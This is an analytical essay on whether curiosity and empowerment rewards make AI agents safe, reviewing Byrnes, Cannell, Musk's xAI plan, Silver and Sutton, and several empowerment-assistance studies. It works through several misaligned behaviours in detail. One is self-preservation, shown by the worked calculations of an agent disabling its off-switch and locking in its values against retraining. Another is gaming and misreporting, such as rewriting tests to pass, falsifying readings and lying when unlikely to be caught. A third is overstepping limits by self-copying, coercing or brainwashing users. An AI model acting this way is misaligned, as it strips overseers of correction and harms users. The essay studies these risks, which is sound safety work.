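We can test code that a model writes by running it, but nobody has a comparable test for whether an agent's goals are good for people. The formulas for prediction and control also have no term that refers to people. How dangerous that is depends on the formula and on whether the agent's plans aim at what the formula rewards.

### When prediction or control is the final goal

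The simplest argument that such an agent would be dangerous has four premises:

1. The agent's plans aim at prediction or control for its own sake.
2. More resources and less interference from people would give it more of either.
3. Neither goal gives any weight to human welfare.
4. The agent is able to take resources from people and to stop them from interfering.

If all four are true, the agent will harm people whenever that brings it more knowledge or control than leaving them alone, even if it isn't hostile to them.

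The definition of empowerment implies that an agent seeking control has a reason to prevent interference. Suppose an agent can choose among 1,024 outcomes, which gives it 10 bits of control, but there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first, whatever it does. Its choice then matters only 80% of the time, so its empowerment is 0.8 × 10 = 8 bits. Disabling the switch would gain it 2 bits. An agent that seeks knowledge has a similar reason to disable the switch, since it learns nothing while switched off. The agents that SEE trained in Craftax-Classic also learned to protect themselves without any reward for it.

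Learning progress, unlike control, can run out. An agent rewarded only for learning has no reason to seize anything once it understands everything within its reach. But it could do a lot of harm before then, and a capable agent can extend its reach. It may also finish learning about people long before it finishes learning about physics. It would then have no reason to keep people alive, but it could still use their power stations to continue studying physics.

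A short horizon gives more protection. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it runs, and after each step there is a 1% chance that someone switches it off for good. It can disable the switch, but this takes five steps, during which it gets no reward.

| γ | Expected return if it leaves the switch alone | Expected return if it disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 5.6 |
| 0.95 | 16.8 | 14.7 |
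| 0.99 | 50.3 | 90.4 |

Only the agent with γ = 0.99 disables the switch. If the job took one step instead of five, the agent with γ = 0.95 would disable it too, and any agent may do harm if the reward is immediate. Short horizons also make agents less useful. Byrnes raises this objection to MONA, a DeepMind technique that limits how far ahead an agent is rewarded for planning during training. He thinks the most capable agents will probably need long-term goals, though he regrets it.

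Designers could also add constraints. If the rule is not to cause signs of distress, an agent could obey it by cutting off the microphones. Byrnes has sketched a broader constraint, in which the agent gives each plan one score for its main goal and another for how well the plan fits the idea that "the humans will remain in control". The word "remain" matters because an agent that only had to leave people in control at the end could rule them for a century first. Even with the right wording, the designer has to find the concept of human control inside a learned world model, and the agent still benefits from any gap between that concept and what people meant.

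Another solution would be to leave intrinsic rewards out, but Byrnes thinks some kind of curiosity drive is essential for training a capable agent in a complex environment, so he expects programmers to include one. He also thinks such a drive makes the agent less safe, because the agent may satisfy its curiosity at the expense of things people value. He imagines an AI outside a burning house that wants to save him but is also curious about what people do when they are on fire.

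Someone objected that a rescuer needs curiosity to consider all the options, such as a nearby fire hose. Byrnes replied that an agent that wants to save a person will look for the hose anyway, just as people read very boring books when they need the information. Similarly, AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, plays chess well without a special reward for protecting its queen. Designers might therefore be able to turn curiosity off once an agent is intelligent enough to see why information is useful. This answers the objection well, but it assumes that the agent has a better goal by then and lets the designers make the change.

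### Would a curious agent keep people because they are interesting?

Elon Musk thinks curiosity could make AI safe. When he launched his company xAI in July 2023, he said it would build an AI whose purpose was "just trying to understand the universe", as Fortune (2023) reported. He expected such an AI to be on humanity's side because humanity is "much more interesting than not". He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, which raises the question of whose morality to use. In a video that circulated in early 2026, described in The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity*, he still called a maximally curious AI "the safest AI".

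His argument needs four premises, the last of which he leaves unstated:

1. xAI can build an AI whose final goal is to understand the universe.
2. This AI would find people more interesting than anything it could put in their place.
3. It would keep whatever it found interesting.
4. It would treat well whatever it kept.

In his reply, *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies rarely fare well as a result. Finding something interesting doesn't mean treating it well. People can also treat someone well without finding him interesting. A father who tells the same stories every Sunday may no longer interest his children much, but they look after him because they care about him.

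A curious AI might find human suffering as informative as human happiness. Alexander imagines it letting half of humanity flourish while the other half suffers as a control group. The formula for information gain has the same implication. An agent learns less from each new flip of the same coin, and similarly, an AI that had watched free people for years would learn more by putting some of them in a tank than by continuing to watch them.

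The agent could also lose interest. Alexander mentions scientists who made colonies of extremely happy rats, found out what happened, and went back to experiments such as testing how long rats struggle before they drown.

A defender of Musk's plan could reply that a free society stays informative because it keeps inventing things, whereas people in tanks would not. This gives a curious AI a reason to leave people free, but only if nothing else would teach it more for the same resources. Musk compares people with gas, dust and Mars, but the AI would compare them with whatever it could build from the same matter, such as a larger particle accelerator. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from the companion site to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that happy, healthy, free humans are not an efficient way to produce truths. Alexander suggests that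 an AI might dissect a few thousand people to learn basic principles and then run simulations that need few resources. If the AI wasn't sure what it might want to know later, it would have a reason to preserve some people, but perhaps only in storage.

What counts as interesting also depends on the formula. Alexander suspects that under most formal definitions of curiosity, something people would find very boring scores higher than people do. If the reward is prediction error, the screen of coin flips is an example.

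Musk himself has questioned whether people would interest a superior mind. In an interview reported in Vedomosti's *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* (2026), he suggested that aliens may have ignored humans because we are too primitive. In another 2026 interview, which 赵 summarises in *马斯克最新访谈*, he said that people are unlikely to be in control in ten years and compared them to chimpanzees. If he is right, the AI's interest in people may be almost their only protection. He may also expect less from the plan than he once did. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* concludes that he no longer seems very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent.

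It is also unclear how anyone could give an AI this goal. Suppose xAI rewards an AI during training whenever it acts curious, and the AI explores the jungles of Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. Alexander says the same behaviour could come from an AI whose real goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. It could also come from an AI that is curious only about things that already exist, and that would ban people from having children because children would complicate its work.

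If Anyone Builds It cites xAI's chatbot Grok as evidence that nobody can engineer exact desires into an AI. After xAI told it to make politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This is good evidence that telling a model to seek the truth doesn't make it do so. It is weaker evidence about curiosity rewards, because the instruction was text Grok received before the user's message, not a reward given during training.

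Alexander sympathises with Musk's worry about whose morality to use, since an AI with exactly our current values could prevent moral progress. But Musk would still be choosing the AI's goal, and he couldn't undo that choice. If he instead built an AI that follows orders, he could tell it to be curious and tell it to stop if it started to vivisect people. By December 2026, Musk wanted AI to have American values such as freedom of thought and action, according to Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with his earlier objection to programming morality and suggests he no longer relies on curiosity alone.

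### Intrinsic rewards as a temporary start

*Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* distinguishes valuing truth for its own sake from valuing it because it helps with other goals. Cannell's proposal for intrinsic rewards relies on a similar distinction. He agrees that an agent with nothing but intrinsic rewards would be powerful and unaligned, so he wants designers to use them only for bootstrapping. His argument has four premises:

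1. A capable agent needs intrinsic rewards to learn in a complex environment, because simple external rewards teach it too little.
2. A powerful agent will learn a model of what people value in any case, as part of its world model.
3. Designers can make that model part of the agent's own goals, as empathy does in people.
4. These goals take over before the agent can do serious harm.

Cannell thinks the third premise describes the hard part. He says the system for empathy is probably more fragile than curiosity or empowerment and may be difficult to scale up. He expects most attempts to point a powerful agent at any particular goal to fail, either because the agent never becomes powerful or because it comes to seek power for its own sake.

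Byrnes gives the example of a developer, Alice, who rewards an AI for curiosity and for increases in her bank balance. Cannell calls this obviously disastrous, because once the AI was more capable than people, its best strategy would involve taking control of the account, and Alice would no longer matter. He proposes instead to reward the agent for the control that people have.

Byrnes also warns that learning what people value is different from wanting it. In his example, an observer who sees a man stand in a queue and get ice cream learns how to get ice cream, but joins the queue only if he already wants some. Most people also feel some pull to do what others do, especially people they admire. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which an artificial agent would lack unless someone built them in. Language models are a partial exception because their first stage of training makes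 them imitate human text directly. Byrnes therefore treats apparent kindness as some evidence of good behaviour in a language model, but not in an agent trained mainly by reinforcement learning.

### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

Even if designers add a reward for the right thing, the agent may not learn the goal they had in mind. In specification gaming, the reward function gives a high reward to behaviour the designers didn't want. For example, in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent collected points by driving in circles while its boat was on fire, instead of following the course. A programming agent rewarded for passing tests can replace the tests with a line of code that always reports success.

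In goal misgeneralisation, the reward may be correct throughout training, but the agent learns a goal that matches it only in training, such as "get to the green thing" in the corridor. The mismatch can last because the agent chooses plans by their learned value and receives the reward only after acting.

Byrnes gives the example of a person who avoids an addictive drug. Suppose the drug would give a reward of 10, but the person has learned to value it at −2 after seeing a friend become addicted. A quiet evening at home has a value of 1, so the person stays at home and never receives the reward that would correct the −2. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no later rewards, a single dose would raise the drug's value by 0.5 × (10 + 2) = 6, to 4, and the drug would then seem better than staying at home.

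Someone who worries about this can take naltrexone, a medicine that blocks the pleasure of opioids. If it lowers the reward to 0, a dose raises the drug's value only from −2 to −1, and the person still prefers to stay at home. Because the person had learned a negative value for the drug, they first avoided it despite its reward and then reduced that reward.

This behaviour is a success for the person, but a serious problem for a designer who relies on the reward function to correct an agent. An agent that has learned the wrong goal could avoid the experiences that would change that goal, or rewrite the reward function to agree with it. The reward could still correct the agent after an ordinary mistake, but the correction would come too late if the agent had already copied itself onto computers that the designers don't control.

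### Which values are in force when the agent can protect them?

Cannell's argument therefore depends heavily on timing. Suppose designers steadily reduce the weight of curiosity in the reward from 100% to 0% over 100 days and replace it with concern for people. If on day 40 the agent becomes able to block further changes, curiosity still has a weight of 60%, and the agent has a reason to keep it there.

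Learned values also lag behind the reward, as they did in the corridor. If the designers switched off the curiosity reward and each update removed 5% of the remaining value, about half of it would be left after 14 updates. The designers would have to change the reward and wait for the values to catch up before the agent became able to resist. Nobody knows how to tell when an agent will reach that point, and values that are right by then could still drift later.

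Byrnes is glad that a reinforcement learning agent might never become addicted to its reward signal, but very unhappy that it might lock in its values before they match what its programmers want.

### Do trained agents aim at reward at all?

Researchers disagree about how far the drug example applies to machines. Those who doubt that trained agents aim at reward compare training to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but didn't make them care only about that. One critic replies that people are weak evidence, because human brains do much more than search for behaviour that earns reward.

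Byrnes takes the middle position that a trained agent won't necessarily try to maximise reward. Early in training, finishing the task and getting the reward nearly always go together, so an agent may come to want either or both. If it mostly wants to finish the task, and is intelligent enough to foresee the result of getting the reward without finishing it, it may avoid situations where that could happen, as people avoid cocaine.

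The critic answers that this requires an almost perfect match between the task and the reward. When people rate an agent's answers, the agent can nearly always get slightly higher ratings by working out what the raters will like, so training keeps pushing it towards reward. Byrnes replies that other features of the training process can favour behaviour that earns slightly less reward.

Safety also depends on the training algorithm. In one example from this debate, an agent likes raspberries and discovers that its designer will reward it for eating blueberries. If training keeps or discards whole policies according to their total reward, the agent should eat the blueberries, so that training preserves its policy, including its taste for raspberries. If training instead strengthens whatever led to each reward, as TD learning does, the agent should avoid blueberries, because eating them would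 teach it to want them.

Another example is an agent that receives a reward when someone presses a red button on a wall. Byrnes thinks the agent will probably want the button pressed, and may try to seize it, but probably won't want to break open the wall and connect the wires directly. Connecting them once would make the agent want to do it again, but before that first attempt it might judge the plan to be bad by the values it already has. A sceptic finds this fragile, since a slightly more intelligent agent might target the wire instead of the button, and then its own reward circuit.

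The agent could be unsafe whether it aims at reward or at a goal it learned during training. If it aims at reward, it has a reason to seize control of the reward signal, or to deceive itself if the reward depends on its own estimates. If it aims at a learned goal, it has a reason to protect that goal. The remedies that could work depend on which of these it aims at. A designer can redirect a reward-seeking agent by changing what earns reward, as long as the agent can't seize the signal, but an agent with a different goal may avoid the new reward altogether.

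### Letting users adjust the reward

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Rich Sutton propose to keep changing an agent's reward as people use the agent. They predict that agents will learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurements of the world such as profit, exam results or energy consumption. A neural network would combine these measurements to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and step count. The network would then be adjusted based on the user's satisfaction.

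This is another outer loop, with user feedback as its measure of success. In an interview, Silver gave the example of an AI that makes too many paperclips. As soon as this began to distress people, their feedback would change the reward and the AI would aim for something else.

The proposal is safe only if these premises hold:

1. At least one combination of the signals leads to good behaviour.
2. Users notice bad behaviour and report it in time.
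3. Their feedback moves the reward towards a good combination.
4. The agent doesn't manipulate the feedback or prevent the change.

Byrnes mainly objects to the first premise. A flexible way of choosing among the network's combinations of a hundred signals doesn't help if every combination leads a powerful agent to do something terrible. He calls this space of reward functions a "100-dimensional snake pit". For example, he imagines an AI rewarded for its user's fitness that forces the user to exercise forever on pain of death.

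Suppose a fitness agent has three plans, with the following scores out of 10.

| Plan | Steps | Sleep | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give advice | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Force the user to exercise and rest | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Falsify the readings | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With any positive weights that add up to 1, the plans score 5, 8 and 10. Changing the weights can't put advice first, because it scores lowest on every signal.

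One answer is to add more signals to the reward. Suppose it includes the user's reported satisfaction with a weight of w, and the user rates advice at 8 and force at 1. Advice now scores 5 + 3w and force scores 8 − 7w, so advice beats force if w is above 0.3. Some reward functions in the wider set therefore rule out force, while none in the original set did. But if the agent can also falsify the satisfaction reports, that plan still scores 10 whatever the weights.

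Silver and Sutton suggest in a footnote that human feedback could count as the agent's overall reward, with the other signals only helping to earn it. Byrnes replies that the agent could then force or manipulate people into giving better feedback.

A more practical answer is that engineers already fix specification gaming when they see it, and companies have good commercial reasons to do so. They might add checkpoints to the boat race, for instance. Byrnes agrees this will work for a while and expects companies to correct visible faults such as flagrant lying and cheating. But he thinks it will fail once an agent can plan for the possibility that someone will turn it off or edit it. Such an agent could behave well until no one could correct it.

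Another suggestion is to search for good reward functions in simulations where agents have to cooperate. Byrnes accepts that some settings will need trial and error, because people with extreme levels of almost any innate drive have serious problems. But the search must start from a set that contains good reward functions, and agents may behave differently outside the simulation. They might learn compassion for other AIs but not for humans.

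Byrnes's objection is strongest for agents that can coerce people or tamper with measurements. For a fitness app that can only send messages, adjusting the weights may work well enough. Byrnes thinks the proposed space probably contains a good reward function, since some intelligent and ambitious people are also kind, but Silver and Sutton haven't identified one.

### Rewards that depend on what the agent is thinking

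Byrnes suspects that a good reward function would have to take account of the agent's thoughts. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* illustrates this by comparing a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. The two are the same in practice if the reward function can detect only lies that someone catches.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 2 for each lie and a penalty of 10 if someone catches it. If people catch half of its lies, the average reward for a lie is 2 − 5 = −3, so training discourages lying. If they catch only one in ten, the average is 2 − 1 = 1, and training encourages it. An agent that can tell these situations apart learns to lie when people are unlikely to notice.

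Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's outward behaviour and its effects. He argues that such rewards will eventually lead powerful agents to pretend to cooperate until they get a chance not to. Other rewards depend on the agent's internal state, and he thinks the human drives behind compassion and morality are among them. If each of two buttons made a rabbit disappear, one painlessly and one painfully, and then made the person who pressed it forget, most people would choose the painless one. They would feel the same afterwards either way, but the thought of the rabbit's pain would already bother them as they decided.

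Byrnes also counts curiosity as a reward that depends on internal state. But curiosity rewards measure the state of the agent's world model, and preventing deception would require measuring the agent's intentions.

| Reward | What it depends on | Effect of a lie that nobody catches |
|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | The user's report | Positive if the lie pleases the user |
| Learning progress | Improvement in the world model | Positive if the agent learns how people respond |
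| Penalty for deceptive intent | The agent's plans | Negative if the designer can detect the intent |

A reward for learning progress depends only on how much the agent's predictions improve. The agent therefore gets the same reward for learning about the human body by examining a volunteer or by dissecting a prisoner, if its predictions improve equally.

A penalty for deceptive intent would at least measure something relevant, but it would require a reliable way to read the agent's plans. If the detector missed some kinds of deceptive plan, training would favour them, just as it favours lies that people don't catch. Byrnes has proposed parts of a mechanism for human compassion, including the predictor in the spider example, but he says he has no complete plan for a safe reward function and doesn't believe anyone else has one.

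## Rewarding an agent for the control that humans have

Cannell thinks a safe reward function could be much simpler than Byrnes expects. He would keep the reward for control but base it on the control that people have, so the agent would gain nothing from its own power as such. Its reward would increase when people became healthier, richer or better informed, because all of these let them do more. The agent also wouldn't need a detailed model of what each person values, since almost anyone can use health, money and knowledge.

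### Cannell's four options

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell claims that at least one of these statements must be true:

1. Instrumental convergence is false in realistic environments. (Instrumental convergence is the claim that empowerment helps agents with almost any goal.)
2. A drive for approximate empowerment isn't useful for an advanced AI.
3. An advanced AI won't learn models of itself and others.
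4. A selfish AI and an altruistic AI differ only in whose empowerment they maximise.

He rejects the first three, which leaves the fourth. An altruistic AI would then be about as easy to build as a selfish one, and most technical obstacles would apply to both.

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) summarises a theorem by Alex Turner and colleagues that supports instrumental convergence. Roughly, if one action leads to a set of outcomes and another leads to a similar but larger set, the second action is best for most reward functions. Suppose one road leads to a single town and another leads to three. If a traveller is equally likely to prefer any of the four towns, the second road is the right choice three times in four. An assistant that knows nothing else about the traveller should therefore choose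 the second road, but it will be wrong one time in four.

Cannell adds that it would be good news if instrumental convergence were false, because AIs would have less reason to seek power. However, it could hold for an AI with long-term goals even if it fails for many of people's short-term goals.

He thinks the usefulness of an empowerment drive mostly follows from instrumental convergence, but this is doubtful. An agent that plans well can acquire options as a means to its goals without being rewarded for having them. AlphaZero, for example, protects its queen without being rewarded for keeping it. Designers might build a capable agent from curiosity and task rewards alone, and it would then have no empowerment reward to redirect towards people.

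The third option is the easiest to reject, because an AI that deals with people has to predict them. But its model of people may not include a concept of empowerment precise enough to maximise. Byrnes says his own concept of empowerment isn't robust, because he has no idea how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. He would prefer that designers work out a formula and give the AI many worked examples during training.

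The four options also leave out the possibility that the first three are all false and an altruistic AI still needs more than a change of target. An agent has a direct record of its own actions, but it must work out who counts as a person and what that person is doing. It would also have to serve many people rather than a single self. And it might need to care about how people feel, which empowerment doesn't measure.

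Choosing the right reward also doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn the intended goal. Byrnes imagines someone who feels bad when they learn that another person is helpless. Helping would remove the bad feeling, but so would avoiding the thought or deciding that the other person doesn't matter.

### Opening doors for a stranger

Franzmeyer and his colleagues built an early version of such an agent. A "leader" pursues a reward that the helper never learns about, and the helper's own reward is the amount of choice the leader has. They measured choice in three ways:

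| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Discrete choice | The number of states the leader can reach in n steps |
| Entropic choice | The entropy of the leader's state after n steps |
| Immediate choice | The entropy of the leader's next action |

In a world without randomness, entropic choice equals the information that the leader's usual actions carry about its future state. In a noisy world, it also includes the entropy that noise adds. Immediate choice takes the least computation, but it measures indecision as well as freedom. A leader that picks each of four actions equally often scores 2 bits, while one that knows what it wants and takes the same action 97% of the time scores 0.24 bits.

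In one small grid, an apple lies behind a door that stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. Helpers with a long horizon and a high discount factor stayed on the switch, so the leader got the apple. In another grid, the door is always open and the apple is at the end of a dead end. The long-horizon helper moved out of the way, but a helper with a short horizon and a high discount factor stood at the entrance and kept the leader out.

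The leader can reach few places in one or two steps from a dead end. Over twelve steps it can walk in and out again, so going in reduces its choice only slightly. A longer horizon would not help if the leader could never come back out.

Cannell relies on long horizons to make empowerment a good substitute for people's goals, but longer horizons didn't help every method. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested Assistance via Empowerment (AvE), which Yuqing Du and colleagues introduced in 2020. The AvE helper left the dead end open when it looked one step ahead, but blocked it when it looked three or twelve steps ahead. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that AvE's measure includes some of the helper's own empowerment.

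The researchers tested immediate choice in two larger games. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The helper trained on the leader's choice did about as well as one trained on the leader's actual reward. In a game of tag, three helpers trained on the leader's choice protected the leader from pursuers better than helpers trained on its reward. This is probably because the measure of choice gives feedback at every step, while the leader's main penalty comes only when a pursuer catches it. In both games, though, the researchers computed the leader's choice directly from its policy, which no assistant could do for a person.

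### Effective empowerment

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, proposed training an assistant to maximise a person's effective empowerment, which it can estimate from experience. As with the hiker on the mountain top, this counts only the control that the person actually uses:

E = expected sum of γᵗ × I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the person's action at time t, sₜ is the current state, and s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later, about ten on average when γ = 0.9.

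Someone who faces two doors and always takes the left one therefore has 1 bit of ordinary empowerment but no effective empowerment.

The assistant learns to predict the future both with and without knowing the person's action. Its reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities it gave to what later happened. If knowing the action raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.5, the reward is 1 bit.

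Myers and colleagues also prove a link between this measure and what people want:

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

J is the person's average reward, β is how reliably they choose the better action, and e is about 2.72. For a given β, quadrupling effective empowerment doubles the minimum reward the theorem guarantees. The proof assumes that γ is close to 1, that the person can reach every state, and that their possible reward functions don't favour any state overall. As in Ji and colleagues' guarantee, J averages over many possible goals, so a person with unusual goals could still do badly.

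In a grid where a simulated person had to get past movable blocks, the new method and AvE did about equally well with two blocks. With more blocks, the new method did much better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The researchers then used Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes together. The simulated person learned to play by imitating human players. The table shows the score with each type of assistant.

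| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Infers the reward | AvE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new assistant scored 21% to 40% higher than a random one. It also outscored the assistant that used reward inference, but that result means less because the reward-inference assistant was no better than random in two kitchens and far worse in the third. In one scene, the new assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. Following the person in this way increased the effect of what the person had done.

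Myers and colleagues did not test the assistant with real people. The assistant also has to observe the person's actions, and the researchers warn that it might earn reward without helping if it could restrict its own observations.

### Stopping where the programmer has a decision to make

Some of the same researchers applied the idea to coding assistants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) addresses a common annoyance, in which an assistant writes a long block of code and the programmer then has to find and fix the part that rests on a wrong guess. The paper's method, Empower, trains a language model to write the predictable code and stop before the programmer's next decision.

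1. The method takes an existing program and cuts it at a random point.
2. A language model computes the probability of each possible continuation in the original text, from one token upwards.
3. The method keeps the longest continuation whose total probability is above a threshold.
4. The assistant learns to write that continuation and then stop.

Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5. Their running product is 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.43. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

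Predictability is linked to empowerment because a predictable action can't carry much information about the future. But an unpredictable action can also carry little information. For example, a variable's name may be hard to predict and make no difference to the program, yet the assistant would still stop and leave the choice to the programmer.

The researchers trained assistants on solutions that the language model Gemma-3-27B-it had written for 4,138 programming problems, then had the same model play the programmer. Empower raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over an assistant trained to continue the text without Empower's stopping rule.

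They also ran a double-blind study with 18 people, who compared Empower with an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 14 | 4 |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 11 | 7 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

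The differences in preference, acceptance and deletions were statistically significant, but the difference in relevance was not. People accepted a larger share of Empower's suggestions but fewer in total, about 17 each compared with 21. They may have just liked an assistant that interrupted less. That would still be a useful result, but weak evidence that Empower gave them more control over the program.

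Ellis and colleagues note that someone could train an assistant to empower itself, which would create a power-seeking agent, and say their own method doesn't pose this risk. That seems right for Empower, which only learns to complete predictable text, but it doesn't follow for an agent that makes long-term plans to increase people's control.

### The pilot who wants to land

A commenter on Cannell's essay describes an experiment in which AvE helped pilots land a simulated spacecraft. The assistant's reward combined the game's reward with the pilot's empowerment. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the assistant overrode the pilot and made the spacecraft hover.

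For example, suppose a craft hovers above four landing pads and can't take off again once it lands. The pilot has 2 bits of control over where it goes next while it hovers, and none after it lands. With γ = 0.9, hovering forever is worth 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 bits and landing is worth 0. If the game gives 10 points for landing and each bit counts for w points, the assistant lets her land only if 10 > 20w, which means w < 0.5.

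Cannell replies that the game is too short. If the pilot had limited fuel and years of life ahead of her, a safe landing would give her the most control in the long run. We can represent this by giving her places to visit after she lands. One pad is at a base with eight places to visit, and another is in a valley with two.

| Choice | Control per step (bits) | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Land at the base | 3 | 30 |
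| Hover | 2 | 20 |
| Land in the valley | 1 | 10 |

The assistant would now land, but only at the base. It would keep the pilot in the air rather than land in the valley, even if she prefers the valley. If the valley were the only place to land and she had fuel for ten more steps, it would still hover until the last moment, for a total of 16.5. A longer horizon reduces the hovering but doesn't make the assistant respect the pilot's wish to settle in a place with fewer options.

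Many ordinary decisions have this form. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has fewer choices of where to go on holiday after having a child. They don't want assistants to discourage families from having children. Cannell accepts that an agent serving a few specific people might try to end reproduction, though he thinks the problem shrinks as the agent serves more of humanity.

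### Fun, suffering and the wish to stop

Byrnes's main objection is that people want to have fun and avoid suffering for their own sake. An agent that only maximised people's empowerment would want them to accumulate resources and never spend any.

Cannell answers that most spending converts one kind of empowerment into another. Dinner with friends turns money into social ties, and a trip in a submarine turns it into knowledge and a good story. He admits exceptions, such as an expensive meal alone. To handle these, he would add a learned model of people's short-term wants and use empowerment only for the long term, which explains the "almost" in his title.

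This compromise is sensible, but it loses part of the proposal's appeal because designers would again need a model of what people value, along with a rule for trading those values off against empowerment. It also leaves a disagreement about the long term unresolved. Cannell thinks the values furthest from empowerment are the most likely to change anyway. Byrnes replies that these values determine whether the distant future is worth having, so how they change matters a great deal.

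The hardest case in the discussion is suicide. A commenter imagines a person who has lived well for 500 years and decides to die. Cannell agrees that an agent devoted to her empowerment would not want her to die, and he sees this as an advantage of his approach. He gives the example of a happy man who becomes suicidal because of a brain tumour. Before the tumour, the man would have wanted someone to step in, and even while suicidal he would probably choose a cure if he had one.

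That is a good argument for protecting people in a crisis, since many of them would later be glad of it, but it doesn't apply to the original case, in which the person isn't ill. Cannell also suggests that she might by then be so powerful that the agent's wishes wouldn't matter. The commenter replies that if she has to overpower or bargain with the agent, the design has failed, and that the same conflict would arise over any choice that slightly reduced her options.

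### When people's control conflicts

An assistant that empowers one person can take control away from another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps booking the best meeting rooms for a manager, so nobody else can use them.

They tested this in 400 random layouts of a small grid, with an assistant, its user and a bystander. The user and the bystander walk to goals, and boxes can block their way. The researchers measured the bystander's effective empowerment over three steps, and counted the bystander as disempowered if this empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often the bystander was disempowered.

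| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stood on the bystander's goal or in a narrow gap. When a bystander started trapped in a corner, the assistant left the box where it was, because moving it did not help the user. A random assistant might have freed the bystander by accident, so comparing the two counts some failures to help as harm.

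In the last row, maximising the user's empowerment looks much safer than inferring the user's goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because the assistant's calculation was based on a bystander who moves at random, so the assistant had little reason to freeze anyone. A more accurate model of the bystander might remove that protection.

They also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new reward increased the bystander's control in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals under the new reward. The researchers know of no correct way to weight the two people's empowerment.

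A sum also doesn't depend on how control is distributed, so ten people with 1 bit each have the same total as one person with 10 bits and nine with none. Cannell suggests treating humanity as a single coordinated agent, but isn't sure this would work. He also says that an agent serving all of humanity might tolerate some suicides, because they would hardly change the total. It could tolerate other losses to individuals for the same reason. Myers and colleagues say that anyone could reverse the sign of the reward and use such an agent to weaken political opponents.

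### Changing what people want

An agent can also increase people's control by changing the people. Byrnes compares two plans. In one, the agent spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to someone on Tuesday. In the other, it spends Monday brainwashing the person to want more power, who then gathers more resources from Tuesday onwards. He doesn't see how the formula for empowerment would favour the first plan.

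Cannell replies that an AI more capable than people could make them rich more effectively by doing the work itself. This is a reason to expect less brainwashing, but the reward still does not penalize it. He also expects the agent to persuade people to seek more empowerment, and eventually to alter their minds in other ways once their minds limit what they can do. He thinks such changes would probably be in their long-term interest.

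Effective empowerment depends on how people behave, so it also gives the agent an incentive to make their behavior less predictable. A woman who walks her dog along the same river every morning has no effective empowerment over her route. If the agent made her so unsure that she chose among four routes at random, she would have 2 bits. She would be no freer than before and would have lost a habit she liked.

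### Power in order to help

An agent that wants to empower people still needs some power of its own. Cannell accepts that altruistic and selfish agents would at first make similar plans, since both need knowledge and resources. He calls this probably bad news, because people may not be able to tell the two apart by what the agents do or say. He suggests studying the agents' internal workings and testing them in closed simulations, where any difference might appear before release.

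Even a sincere agent might keep its power for a long time. Suppose it holds resources that would give a person 3 bits of control if it handed them over today. Each year it waits adds 1 bit, but the person gets nothing until the handover, and their control stops growing after it. Waiting another year is worthwhile while γ(b + 1) > b, where b is the number of bits the agent could hand over now. With γ = 0.9 per year, the agent waits until b reaches 9, which takes 6 years. With γ = 0.99, it waits until b reaches 99, which takes 96 years. The long horizon that Cannell recommends therefore makes the agent keep its power for longer.

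The reward gives the agent some reason to let people switch it off, because a working switch is one of their options. But that option is worth at most 1 bit, and people could lose more than that if the switch deprives them of the agent's help, just as the agent that sought control for itself lost 2 bits because of the switch. Disabling the switch would then increase people's control, as the agent measures it.
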